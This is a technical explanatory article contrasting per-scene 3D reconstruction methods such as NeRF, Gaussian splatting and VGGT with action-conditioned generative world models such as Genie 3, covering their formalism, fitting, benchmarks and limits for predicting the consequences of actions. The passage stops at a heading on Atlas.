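# Per-scene 3D reconstruction and learned generative world models: how they differ, and what this means for predicting the consequences of actions

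## Two kinds of model of the world, and the terms needed to compare them

A per-scene 3D reconstruction is a digital copy of one place or object. A computer fits it to photographs and can then show it from positions where nobody took a picture. A generative world model is a large neural network trained on video and other recordings of many places. From a starting image or a description, and often an action, it generates the images a camera would record next, including in places absent from its training data. People who build robots, self-driving cars and games use both to learn what an agent would encounter in a place without sending the agent there.

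Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a mug on it. "What does the mug look like from the left?" is a question about viewpoint, because only the camera moves. "What happens if I push it?" is a question about consequences, and the answer depends on how heavy the mug is, whether there is coffee in it, how slippery the table is and how close the edge is. Photographs of a mug at rest show little of this, so a model can answer the first question almost perfectly and still be unable to answer the second. A model can also produce a sharp, lifelike video of the push in which the mug slides the wrong distance.

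### State, action and observation

Both questions fit into a diagram that reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has used for decades. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a San Francisco company that builds 3D and video models, starts from the same diagram. An agent takes an action that affects the state of the world, then receives an observation and uses it to choose its next action. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including every object and its position, velocity and other properties. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent's sensors. For the robot, the state includes the weight of the mug and the friction of the table, while the observation is a camera image and perhaps a force reading at the wrist.

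The transition p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The observation model O(o | s) gives the probability of each observation o when the world is in state s. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) combines the two in the standard formalism, a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives o but never s. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

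The question about the left side of the mug requires only O. Everything on the table stays fixed while the camera's position and orientation (its pose) change, and we use O to compute the new image. To answer the question about the push, we first need p(s′ | s, a), and then O if we also want an image of the result.

Moving the camera is an action, so a per-scene reconstruction predicts the results of some actions, those that move only the sensor. If a robot rolls half a metre to the left, a good reconstruction of the room will show what the robot sees from there. The important distinction is therefore between actions that move only the sensor and actions that move things in the scene.

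Since the state is hidden, the agent has to work with a belief, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state that the world might be in. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in s′ is proportional to

O(o | s′) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum applies the transition to the old belief, and the factor in front then gives more weight to states that would have produced the sensor readings. Suppose a robot sees an opaque mug only from the side and considers "empty" and "full" equally likely. A gentle push moves an empty mug 90% of the time and a full one 20% of the time. If the robot pushes the mug and it moves, the belief that it is empty rises from 50% to about 82%, because "empty and moved" had probability 0.45 and "full and moved" had 0.10. More photographs from the side would have left the belief at 50%. As *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out, an agent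 may act to gain information as well as to complete a task, and it can only plan such an action if its model contains a transition.

A policy is the rule or network that chooses actions from observations. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write it as p(a_{t+1:t+k} | o_t, l), a distribution over the next k actions given the current observation and, optionally, an instruction l such as "pick up the mug". They write a world model as p(x_{t+1:t+H} | x_t, a_{t:t+H−1}, l), a distribution over the states at the next H steps given the present state x_t (which may be an image), a series of actions and the optional instruction.

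One way to predict those H steps is to apply the first action, feed the predicted state back in, apply the second action, and so on. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, as is the real sequence produced when the robot carries out the actions on the actual table. A test is closed loop if the agent's actions change what it observes next. Playing a recorded video to a policy and comparing its choices with the human operator's is not a closed-loop test, because the next frame is the same whatever the policy chooses. The recording also shows only the push that the operator made. The result of a harder push is a counterfactual, which the recording alone cannot show.

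### Two differences, four kinds of system

Systems that model a place differ in where their parameters come from and, separately, in whether they describe how the place looks or how it changes.

A Gaussian splat represents a scene as many coloured, semi-transparent 3D blobs, which a computer adjusts until they reproduce photographs of that one scene. VGGT, a feed-forward reconstruction network, learned from many scenes how images relate to geometry, and it turns photographs of a new scene into 3D structure in one pass, without being fitted to that scene. Neither takes a push as input, but PhysTwin does. It fits a model of masses and springs to video of a person handling one soft object, such as a rope or a stuffed toy, and then computes how that object would move under other forces. Such a physics-based model of a particular thing is often called a digital twin. Genie 3, Google DeepMind's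 interactive video model, generates a scene frame by frame from a text prompt and the user's actions.

| | Fitted to one scene | Trained across many scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Appearance only** (how does the mug look from the left?) | A Gaussian splat of the table | VGGT, a feed-forward reconstruction model |
| **Change under actions** (what happens if I push it?) | PhysTwin, a physical digital twin of one object | Genie 3, an action-conditioned video model |

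Writers usually compare the top left cell with the bottom right. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) compare their model with Gaussian splatting and with NeRFs, which are functions, usually small neural networks, that store the colour and density of one scene. They write that those methods also allow consistent navigation but depend on an explicit 3D representation, whereas Genie 3's worlds are "far more dynamic and rich". Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford-based group writing about documentary photography, makes the same comparison for a different reason. A splat takes its geometry and colour from dozens or hundreds of photographs of a real place, and the group worries that viewers will find it harder to tell such scenes from synthetic ones.

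Both comparisons are fair as far as they go, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter's "dynamic" relates to the table's rows, while Starling Lab's concern relates to its columns. The two corners being compared differ in both row and column, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one difference to the other. For example, PhysTwin is fitted to a single object and responds to forces, so being fitted to a single scene does not explain why a splat of a physical table cannot predict what a push would do. Nor does training on many scenes guarantee a response to forces, as VGGT shows. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list among Genie 3's limitations that it cannot reproduce real locations with perfect geographic accuracy. This limitation relates to the columns, because a video model that accepted no actions would have the same trouble with a place it had never seen.

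A model's file format does not indicate which cell it belongs in. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes a product, also called Marble, that builds a 3D world from text, images, video or a rough layout and exports it as Gaussian splats, meshes or video. A splat from Marble opens in the same software as a splat fitted to photographs of a kitchen, but if Marble's input was a sentence, there is no real kitchen to check the splat against.

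The columns are also better read as two ends of a scale. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a newer model that reconstructs scenes from as few as one image or more than a hundred, and generates what the images don't show. In one demonstration, Atlas turned a single ground-level photograph of a garden into an aerial view in which the garden was accurate and the rest was generated. Adding a photograph of a cottage beside the garden corrected the cottage, and adding one of the main house corrected what remained. The company also says that Atlas "aids in building" simulations of how objects move and interact. That would put it partly in the bottom row, but the wording doesn't make clear how much of the motion Atlas predicts and how much comes from other software.

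The table's rows are also matters of degree. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) ranks claims about world models, from weakest to strongest, as plausible, controllable or actionable. A plausible model predicts states that are consistent with one another, so the mug keeps its shape and is still there after the arm has passed in front of it. A controllable model also predicts the effect of an intervention correctly, so a harder push sends the mug further. An actionable model's predictions improve decisions, so a robot that uses the model to choose its pushes should get the mug to its target more often than a robot without it. Genie 3's level is less certain than its place in the table suggests. Its users can navigate and can type in events such as a change of weather or a new character, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter themselves say that the agent does not necessarily perform those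 events and that the range of actions it can perform directly is limited.

### The dispute over the term "world model"

Nearly every system in the table has been called a world model, or part of one. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, and neural network researchers had taken up the idea by the early 1990s. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave it an influential modern form, with one network to compress images and another to predict how the compressed codes change over time. That usage is about prediction, but *From 2D to 3D Cognition* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of "general world models", treats 3D representations, including NeRF and Gaussian splatting, as one of the subject's two foundations. The term therefore covers both methods that draw a static scene from new angles and methods that predict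 what a push will do.

In a June 2026 essay, World Labs calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI and sorts the systems by what they output. Renderers output observations, meaning pixels for people to look at, and are judged on visual fidelity. Genie 3 and World Labs' own real-time video model, RTFM, are in this group. Simulators output state in a form that people and programs can compute on, so their geometry and physics have to be accurate. Planners take an observation and a goal and output actions. According to the essay, the same knowledge should in principle let a model render a cup from any angle, simulate pushing it and plan a hand movement to pick it up.

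This is a helpful way to sort products, and it matches the loop described earlier, with the renderer corresponding to the observation model and the simulator to the transition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that it classifies outputs and leaves open what the internal model is or how to build it, since a single internal model could yield pixels, states or actions depending on the query. Marble illustrates a second difficulty. World Labs presents it as the company's first move into simulation because it exports collision meshes along with splats. A collision mesh gives a physics engine the position of the mug's surface, but the engine still needs the mug's mass and coefficient of friction, so the Shanghai team warns against confusing such a mesh with a complete learned model of physical dynamics.

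World Labs also has a commercial interest in how the categories are defined. In its essay, the company calls the simulator the most consequential of the three, and it sells systems that it places in or near that category. Marble has been generally available since November 2025, and World Labs now offers tools and a developer interface built on Atlas. The chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of the company for $8.2 billion in November 2026, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

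Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants "world model" to have a narrower meaning. On a podcast quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he said, "World model is quickly becoming a buzzword," and added that for him it is something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he described this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state, which is p(s′ | s, a) in words. A splat of the table does not meet this definition, however good it looks. Like World Labs, LeCun has a commercial interest in how the term is defined, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

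Robotics researchers mostly favor the narrow reading. Hou and colleagues say that a world model has to capture how the future changes under actions that matter to a robot, and that generating plausible video is not enough. They define actions broadly, though, and count a language instruction as one.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition of a world model and proposes two terms. "Predictive world models" forecast future states from actions and support decisions, while "generative world simulators" produce realistic sensory data, with or without interactive control. The World Labs essay uses "simulator" in a nearly opposite sense. The survey's simulators include systems that only generate convincing video, which World Labs would call renderers.

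This disagreement makes results hard to compare. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it helps an agent do its task better. As *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes, two papers can therefore both report strong progress on "world models" and have no result in common to compare. A single model can also do well on one test and badly on the other. It may track the few facts that decide whether the mug falls but draw the mug badly, or draw the mug beautifully but fail to track the coffee.

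From here on, "world model" means a learned model that predicts future observations or states, which is close to LeCun's usage. Such a model is action-conditioned if it takes the agent's actions as input, and generative if it learned from diverse data and samples possible futures, usually as video. In this sense, Genie 3 is a world model, while the splat and VGGT are reconstructions, and PhysTwin is a physical simulation of one object whose constants are estimated from video.

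## Fitting a 3D representation to one scene

Two papers established the methods now used to fit a 3D representation to photographs of one scene. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan et al., 2020) stores the scene in a small neural network called a neural radiance field. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) replaces the network with many semi-transparent blobs, which a graphics card can draw much faster. The fitting procedure is nearly the same for both.

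### From photographs to a fitted scene

Photographs usually don't record where the camera was, so the first step is to estimate each camera pose. Structure-from-motion software finds the same small details in many photographs, such as a corner of the table or a chip in the mug's glaze. It then solves for the camera poses and the 3D positions of those details together, producing one pose per photograph and a sparse cloud of 3D points. The later steps treat the poses as correct, so an error in a pose can cause blur or misplaced geometry.

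Next, the program creates an initial representation. For a NeRF, this is a network that has not yet learned anything about the scene. For a splat, Kerbl and colleagues put one round blob on each point of the sparse cloud and set its size from the distances to its three nearest neighbours.

The program then repeats a loop. It takes some pixels from the photographs, renders the same pixels from the same camera poses, and measures the difference in colour. Because every operation in the renderer is differentiable, the program can calculate how the difference would change if it increased any one parameter slightly. It then uses gradient descent, moving all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the difference. Mildenhall and colleagues used 4,096 pixels at a time and needed 100,000 to 300,000 repetitions. Gaussian splatting typically takes 30,000.

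The difference in colour is the photometric loss. For a NeRF it is a sum of squared errors over the rays r in the batch, where Ĉ(r) is the rendered colour and C(r) the photographed one:

L = Σᵣ ‖Ĉ(r) − C(r)‖²

Kerbl and colleagues use the loss L = (1 − λ) L₁ + λ L_D-SSIM, with λ = 0.2. L₁ is the average absolute difference between pixel values, and L_D-SSIM penalises differences in local contrast and structure.

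Splatting also changes the number of parameters during the fit. Every 100 repetitions, the program looks for blobs where a small shift in position would still sharply reduce the loss, which usually means the area around them is poorly reconstructed. It copies the small ones, splits the large ones in two, and deletes any blob that has become almost transparent.

### How a pixel gets its colour

A NeRF is a function F(x, d) = (c, σ). It takes a point x in space and a viewing direction d, and returns the colour c seen at x when looking in that direction, and the density σ at x. Density depends only on position, but colour may also depend on direction, so the highlight on a glazed mug can shift as the camera moves.

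To render a pixel, the program follows a ray r(t) = q + t d from the camera's centre q, where t is the distance along the ray. The colour of the pixel is

C(r) = ∫_{t_n}^{t_f} T(t) σ(r(t)) c(r(t), d) dt, with T(t) = exp(−∫_{t_n}^{t} σ(r(s)) ds).

The limits t_n and t_f are the near and far ends of the ray, and s is a distance along it between t_n and t. T(t) is the transmittance, the fraction of light from distance t that reaches the camera. A point therefore contributes a lot to the ray's colour if it is dense and has little in front of it.

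In practice the program evaluates the network at N points and replaces the integral with a sum:

Ĉ(r) = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, with αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢ δᵢ) and Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁).

Here cᵢ and σᵢ are the colour and density at sample i, and δᵢ is the distance to the next sample. The opacity αᵢ runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (solid), and Tᵢ is the fraction of light that gets past all the samples in front of sample i, so T₁ = 1.

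For Gaussian splatting, the sum runs over the blobs that overlap the pixel, from front to back. Watanabe and Konno (2026), in *SprintGS*, write it with an explicit term for the background:

C = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ + T_end b, with αᵢ = kᵢ exp(−mᵢ²/2).

T_end is the fraction of light that passes through all the blobs, and b is the background colour. Each blob has a stored opacity kᵢ, and its effect on a pixel fades as mᵢ increases. mᵢ is the distance from the pixel to the centre of the projected blob, measured in units of the blob's width in that direction. The covariance matrix V = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ describes the blob's 3D shape, where S contains its lengths along three axes and R its rotation. Projected onto the image, this matrix becomes V′ = J W V Wᵀ Jᵀ, where W converts world coordinates to camera coordinates and J is a linear approximation of perspective near the blob.

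Kerbl and colleagues point out that the two methods form an image in the same way. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Mildenhall and colleagues' renderer queries its networks 256 times per ray, or about 164 million times for an image of 800 by 800 pixels. A splat renderer sorts the blobs by depth and blends them.

Suppose a ray meets three samples with opacities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The weight of each sample is its opacity times the fraction of light that passes through the samples in front of it.

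| | Opacity αᵢ | Transmittance Tᵢ | Weight Tᵢαᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sample 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Sample 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.324 |
| Background | | 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036 | 0.036 |

The weights add up to 1. The third sample is the most opaque but contributes less than the second, because the second blocks most of its light.

Partway through the fit, sample 1 might be a wisp of stray haze with brightness 1.0, sample 2 the mug at 0.5, and sample 3 the wall at 0.2, with a black background. The pixel's brightness is then 0.1 + 0.27 + 0.065, about 0.435. If the photograph has 0.40 there, the program can match it by darkening the mug to about 0.44 or by thinning the haze from an opacity of 0.1 to about 0.045. Gradient descent does some of each, and this pixel alone is not enough to determine which change is right.

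### What the finished file contains

A finished NeRF is a set of network weights, about 5 MB in Mildenhall and colleagues' version, that a program can use to compute colour and density at any point. A finished splat is a list of blobs, each described by 59 numbers in the standard version: three for position, three for size, four for rotation, one for opacity and 48 for colour as it varies with viewing direction. Kerbl and colleagues' scenes had one to five million blobs.

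Neither file contains the mug's mass or the table's friction, since no term in the loss depends on them. Neither has a separate entry for the mug. The program placed the blobs to reproduce pixels, so a blob near the base of the mug may also cover a little of the table. Light and shadow are part of the stored colours, so the mug's shadow is a darker patch of table. If someone moved the mug's blobs 20 centimetres, the shadow would stay behind.

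The file has no time dimension either. In a later review, *The Impact and Outlook of 3D Gaussian Splatting*, Kerbl (2025) writes that the classical method assumes a static world in which rendering is "purely a function of viewpoint". The fit therefore provides the observation model O(o | s) for a single state s, the state of the scene when it was photographed.

### Photographs, fitting times and rendering speeds

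Mildenhall and colleagues used 100 views to fit each computer-generated object and 20 to 62 phone photographs for each real scene, keeping an eighth of the photographs for testing. Each fit took one to two days on one graphics processor. When they used 25 views instead of 100 for the computer-generated objects, average PSNR, a score that rises as pixel errors shrink, fell from 31.0 to 27.8 decibels. That drop corresponds to roughly twice the squared error.

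Splatting made both fitting and rendering much faster. On real scenes, Kerbl and colleagues' full fits took 27 to 42 minutes, and the fitted scenes rendered at 134 to 154 frames per second. Mip-NeRF 360, the best NeRF variant of the time, had similar image quality but took 48 hours to fit a scene and about 10 seconds to render each frame.

Fitting a scene now takes a minute or two. Watanabe and Konno timed several methods on the 13 real scenes used by Kerbl and colleagues, all on one RTX 3090 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2022. Nine of those scenes average a little over 200 photographs each. The original splatting code took 1,403 seconds per scene, the method from *FastGS* (2025) took 172 and SprintGS took 80, with about the same image quality. On a further 1,000 scenes, SprintGS averaged 63 seconds. Its splats are also smaller, with between 0.2 and 1 million blobs. These times cover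 only the fitting loop, and every method started from precomputed camera poses and sparse points, so someone with new photographs of a kitchen would wait longer.

Higher resolution takes more computation. *Laplacian Frequency Hierarchies for Efficient 3D Gaussian Splatting Training* (2026) lists three fast methods that, at 2K resolution, fit a scene in about 6 to 10 minutes and render it at 60 to 121 frames per second. Rendering at that speed is still fast enough to provide a simulated robot's camera feed, as long as the robot views the scene from places where the fit is good.

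### Where the photographs determine the scene and where they don't

A second camera can resolve the ambiguity in the single pixel. From the side, its ray may reach the same spot on the mug without passing through the haze, and then only one brightness for the mug fits both photographs. Extra views also constrain a blob's position. In a single image, a blob at half the distance and half the width covers the same pixels. With ten cameras around the table, a blob at the wrong depth appears in the wrong part of most images, and minimising the loss moves it towards the surface where the cameras' rays cross.

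This fails if colour can vary freely with direction, because a set of photographs is then compatible, in principle, with any shape. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues showed this in *NeRF++* (2020) with 50 computer-generated images of a toy bulldozer. They forced the density of a NeRF into the shape of a sphere and fitted only the colours. Each ray hits the sphere at some point from some direction, so the network could store the right pixel colour for that pair. The sphere reproduced the training images very well, but its images from new viewpoints were badly wrong.

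Ordinary NeRFs seldom learn a wrong shape in this way, and Zhang and colleagues think the network's design is the reason. A wrong shape can match the photographs only if its colours change abruptly with viewing direction. NeRF's network represents such colours poorly because it receives the direction only near its last layers and in a coarse encoding. When they substituted a network that treats position and direction alike, image quality on new views fell in all three scenes they tested. This suggests that a NeRF's geometry is correct partly because the network favours colours that change smoothly with viewing direction, a preference that does not come from the photographs.

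Kerbl and colleagues found a related weakness in splats. When a capture lacks some viewing angles, such as when someone photographs only the corner of a room, the fit can assign completely wrong base colours. To address this, they first fit one colour per blob, then add the variation with viewing direction in stages.

The photographs don't constrain places that no camera saw. The loss is a sum over photographed pixels, so if none of their rays reaches the far side of the mug, the loss is the same whether that side has a handle, a crack or empty space. Splats tend to leave such places empty, because the initial blobs sit on details that the cameras saw. In *Filling the Unseen*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe holes in unobserved regions and artifacts in observed ones. They fill the holes with a generative model, whose content comes from other scenes.

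### Moving the camera off the captured path

The standard test largely misses these problems. Researchers hold out every eighth photograph, fit the scene to the rest and compare the renderings with the held-out photographs. People usually take the photographs while walking along a continuous path, so each test image has close neighbours on both sides.

Warburg, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Nerfbusters*, instead recorded two phone videos of each of 12 scenes along different paths. They fitted a NeRF to the first video and tested it on the second, scoring only what the first video had shown. The average PSNR was 17.0 decibels. The images contained distorted surfaces and "floaters", which are patches of density in empty space. A NeRF fitted to both videos scored 25.98, but the gap between the scores overstates the loss from moving the camera, because the second NeRF's training images included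 the test frames. Their repair method used a network trained on 3D shapes to clean up the geometry. It raised the score only to 17.99, partly by deleting doubtful material, which reduced the share of pixels that could be scored from 90% to 63%.

Jia and Appia (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran a better-controlled version. They fitted each scene twice with the same number of photographs, once holding out every eighth photograph and once holding out the same number from a single block of neighbouring viewing angles. Over ten real scenes, the average PSNR of standard splatting was 27.2 decibels when they held out every eighth photograph and 21.3 when they held out a block, which is nearly four times the squared error. For the worst scene, a kitchen counter, it fell from 29.0 to 17.9.

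Jia and Appia found almost the same gap, 5.8 decibels, on 31 photographs that happened to be in both test sets, which suggests that the viewpoints in the missing block were not simply harder to render. A NeRF also lost quality on all nine scenes they tested it on, by 3.7 decibels on average, so blobs are not the cause. Changes to the fitting procedure recovered less than 0.2 decibels. Adding one photograph from the missing block helped more when they chose the one furthest from the existing cameras than when they chose at random. These results suggest that the main problem is missing coverage. Within every scene, quality fell as the angle to the nearest training photograph grew, so this angle is an easily computed warning sign. The test images were on average only 15 degrees from the nearest training photograph, compared with 4 degrees in the standard test.

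Rendered images get worse away from the recorded viewpoints, which in practice limits a simulated agent even when its actions move only the camera. *WildCity* (2026) tested reconstructions of city streets from viewpoints 1, 3 and 5 metres to the side of the recorded route, and every method's images got worse with distance. A traffic lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide, so a self-driving car that changes lanes in such a simulation soon leaves the well-reconstructed area.

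### Fitting a scene that moves

If the scene moves during the recording, researchers can fit the motion too. *Dynamic 3D Gaussians* (2023) lets 200,000 to 300,000 blobs move and rotate from frame to frame while their colour, opacity and size stay fixed. A penalty keeps neighbouring blobs moving together, as parts of a solid object would. *4D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Dynamic Scene Rendering* (2023) instead keeps one set of blobs G and adds a network F that calculates how far each has shifted or changed shape at time t:

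ΔG = F(G, t)

The renderer then draws G + ΔG from any camera pose the user picks. The loss is still photometric, but each rendering must now match the video frame from the same moment. These fits take longer than static ones. On six recorded scenes, Watanabe and Konno's fast version averaged 637 seconds.

Suppose several cameras film a hand pushing the mug ten centimetres across the table. A viewer of the fitted scene can pause the push, run it backwards or watch it from above, but the mug always slides ten centimetres. The function F takes a time t but no action, so it cannot serve as a transition. Changing t only selects a different moment of the same push. Kerbl's review describes dynamic splats as a possible basis for "editable, replayable" volumetric video, which a viewer can watch from any side.

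These fits also don't reliably continue the motion after the recording ends. Lee, Choi and Cho (2026), in *Space-Time Forecasting of Dynamic Scenes with Motion-aware Gaussian Grouping*, call existing methods "fundamentally interpolative" and say the motion these methods produce often degrades outside the recorded period. *ODE-GS* (2025) says the same of several popular methods, though they fill the gaps between recorded moments well. Both papers therefore add a separate model to predict later motion.

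Lee and colleagues first use an image-segmentation network to sort the blobs into objects, which the fit does not do. They require the blobs of a rigid object to move as one body, then train a small network on the fitted paths to extend them. Their forecasts were better than those of earlier methods, which tended to freeze or collapse over long periods. But the forecasting network takes only past motion as input. If the recording stops while the mug is sliding, the network may predict the next few centimetres of the slide, but it cannot predict what a harder push would have done.

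## Learned reconstruction of scenes not seen in training

Per-scene fitting carries no parameters over from one scene to the next, so a program that has fitted ten thousand kitchens needs as many photographs for the next one as it did for the first. In feed-forward reconstruction, engineers train one network beforehand on many scenes with known geometry, then keep its parameters fixed. Given a few photographs of a new scene, the network outputs camera poses, depth or splats in one pass. Reconstructing a new place this way takes much less computation, but the output still describes the place as it was when photographed.

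### How VGGT turns photographs into geometry

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, describe a network that takes anything from one image to a few hundred. For each image Iᵢ it outputs four things:

f(I₁, …, I_N) = (gᵢ, Dᵢ, Pᵢ, Tᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

The camera gᵢ consists of nine numbers: four for rotation, three for translation and two for field of view. At each pixel, the depth map Dᵢ gives the depth of the visible surface, and the point map Pᵢ gives the 3D coordinates of that point on the surface in the first camera's coordinate frame. Tᵢ is a grid of features that a second network uses to follow chosen points from image to image.

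The outputs overlap, since depth and camera together determine the point map, but training on all of them still helps. On ETH3D, a benchmark of laser-scanned scenes, leaving the camera term out of training raised the point map's error from 0.709 to 0.834. After training, computing the points from depth and camera gave a lower error (0.677) than reading them from the point map.

VGGT uses an existing image network, DINOv2, to cut each photograph into small patches and turn each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. It adds a camera token and four spare tokens, called registers, to each photograph. The tokens then pass through 24 blocks of attention, an operation that updates each token using the others. Each block first shares information among tokens from the same photograph, then among tokens from all the photographs, so the network can relate a chip in the mug's glaze in one image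 to the same chip in another. Small output networks then compute the pose from the camera tokens and the depth from the image tokens.

Almost nothing in this design is specific to 3D, so the 1.2-billion-parameter model has to learn perspective from examples. These came from 17 datasets of indoor and outdoor scenes, both real and computer-generated. Some of the 3D labels came from sensors and graphics engines, and others from structure-from-motion, the per-scene method that VGGT competes with. Training took nine days on 64 GPUs.

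VGGT also outputs a confidence for each pixel. In simplified form, the loss for a pixel with depth error e is

w e − α log w,

where w is a weight that the network chooses and α is a constant. For a given error, the loss is smallest at w = α/e, so the network learns to give large weights to pixels where it expects small errors. These weights exist only for pixels in the input photographs.

Photographs alone do not determine the size of a scene, because the images would be identical if every distance doubled, including those between the cameras. The VGGT team therefore divided the distances in each training scene by the average distance of its points from the first camera, and VGGT's outputs are in those units. *Frame-Consistent Feed-Forward 3D Gaussian Splatting from Sparse Unposed Images* (2026) traces errors to this choice when VGGT's poses are fed into a second network that uses a different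 scale. Similarly, a robot arm would need at least one known length, such as how far its camera moved, before it could reach for a mug 40 centimetres away.

### One pass compared with fitting

Wang and colleagues compared how well different methods estimate camera poses on RealEstate10K, a set of videos that none of the methods had trained on, using ten images per scene. The score is the percentage of image pairs whose angular errors fall below a threshold, averaged over thresholds up to 30 degrees. A version of COLMAP, the standard structure-from-motion software, scored 45.2 in about 15 seconds. The best method with per-scene optimisation scored 78.9 in about 10 seconds, and VGGT scored 85.3 in 0.2 seconds.

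VGGT's results still improved with bundle adjustment, an optimisation that shifts all the cameras and 3D points together until the points project onto the right pixels. Adding it raised the score to 93.5 and the time to 1.8 seconds. It helped more on a stricter test, which used tourist photographs of landmarks and error thresholds only up to 3 degrees. VGGT alone scored 39.2 on this test, behind the best method that used optimisation at 59.3, but with bundle adjustment it scored 66.4.

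Other networks output splats directly, and with few photographs they beat a per-scene fit. In a comparison on 4K images with two input images per scene, *Less Gaussians, Texture More* (2026) reports 27.99 decibels for the network and 21.75 for the fit, which took about 30 minutes. The fit also had the advantage of extra images, because structure-from-motion failed on two and the team had to run it on 21. With eight input images, *ReSplat* (2025) beat per-scene splatting by 4.2 decibels across 140 scenes and was about 100 times faster.

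These results are for sparse captures, where a fitted scene can match its few photographs and still get the space between them wrong. They don't show that a single network pass would outperform fitting with 200 photographs. *GradSplat* (2026) found that images rendered from one-pass splats differ even from the input photographs, and that 1,500 steps of optimising the blobs' sizes and rotations removes most of the difference. But according to *Diff3R* (2026), ordinary optimisation of a network's splats can overfit severely when there are few views. To address these problems, both papers train networks together with a refinement step, so the distinction between learned and fitted reconstruction is becoming less clear.

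### VGGT-Ω and the effect of scale

The strongest successor so far is *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut the outputs to cameras and depth, enlarged the network to as many as 10 billion parameters and trained it on 15 times more labelled data than earlier work. They used about 3 million image sequences from existing datasets and another 800,000 that they selected and labelled from 40 million videos. A quarter of those 800,000 contain motion.

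The table gives results for ETH3D, whose scenes are static, and Sintel, an animated film with moving characters and exactly known geometry. The pose score uses thresholds up to 3 degrees, and the depth error is the average error as a share of the true depth.

| | ETH3D pose score | ETH3D depth error | Sintel pose score | Sintel depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 18.8 | 3.6% | 15.0 | 18.9% |
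| VGGT-Ω, 1 billion parameters | 51.5 | 1.2% | 35.5 | 9.4% |
| VGGT-Ω, 10 billion parameters | 56.3 | 0.9% | 40.0 | 8.1% |

These scores come from the paper's October revision. In September, the team released a retrained 1-billion-parameter model to address "a potential concern" with the original. On the project's code page, Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), the new model is the reference for benchmark comparisons.

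The average error in 3D position fell steadily from 0.275 to 0.073 as the team increased the number of training sequences in tenfold steps. Even so, Wang and colleagues write that in a good capture, bundle adjustment can estimate camera angles to within a few hundredths of a degree, and that this precision still matters for fitting a NeRF or a splat. They suggest using the network's output as the starting point for optimisation. For applications that need only poses, *VGGT-μ* (2026) does not predict depth. It has 120 million parameters and estimates the poses of 1,500 frames in 4 seconds, while VGGT-Ω runs out of memory on the same task.

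Training on other scenes also introduces errors from their data. VGGT-Ω sometimes treated people as part of the ground, which its developers attribute to noise in the training data. A splat fitted to one street has its own faults, but none of them come from data on other streets.

### The prior and the likelihood

Bayes' rule separates what the photographs contribute from what the training contributes. Let S be the scene and I the photographs, with known camera poses. Then

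p(S | I) ∝ p(I | S) p(S).

The likelihood p(I | S) measures how well a scene S explains the photographs I. The prior p(S) is the probability of the scene before considering the photographs.

Per-scene fitting relies almost entirely on the likelihood. If pixel errors follow a normal distribution with variance τ², then −log p(I | S) is the NeRF's photometric loss divided by 2τ², plus a constant, so minimising the loss maximises the likelihood. The fit has only a weak prior, such as the NeRF network's tendency to produce colours that change smoothly with viewing direction, and no information about what mugs or kitchens are usually like.

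VGGT's prior is much stronger, as its results on single images show. A single photograph is consistent with any depth along each ray, but VGGT still predicts sensible depths from one, even though its training always used at least two images at a time. Given an oil painting, it recovered the depth of the painted scene, while an earlier network, DUSt3R, returned a slightly distorted plane. The plane would have been closer to the truth for a robot facing the actual canvas, because the canvas is flat.

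To see what happens in places that no camera saw, split the scene into V, everything the cameras saw (including the empty space in front of each surface), and U, the rest. Ignoring shadows and reflections from unseen objects, U has no effect on the pixels, so p(I | V, U) = p(I | V). Bayes' rule then gives

p(V, U | I) = p(V | I) p(U | V).

The photographs constrain the unseen part of the scene, U, only through the visible part, V. VGGT predicts 3D points only for input pixels, so it outputs nothing for U. A generative completion model fills in U by sampling from an approximation of p(U | V) that it learned from other scenes.

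Suppose that 90% of the mugs in the training scenes have a handle, and that a quarter of those have it out of sight at the back. Photographs from the front show no handle. The probability of a hidden one is then

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

A well-trained model would therefore draw a handle in about 69% of its samples and a plain side in the rest, and all the samples would look equally sharp. One photograph from behind would show whether the real mug has a handle, because it would move the back of the mug from U to V. The less the training scenes resemble this kitchen, the less reliable the 69% is.

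### Atlas: completing a garden

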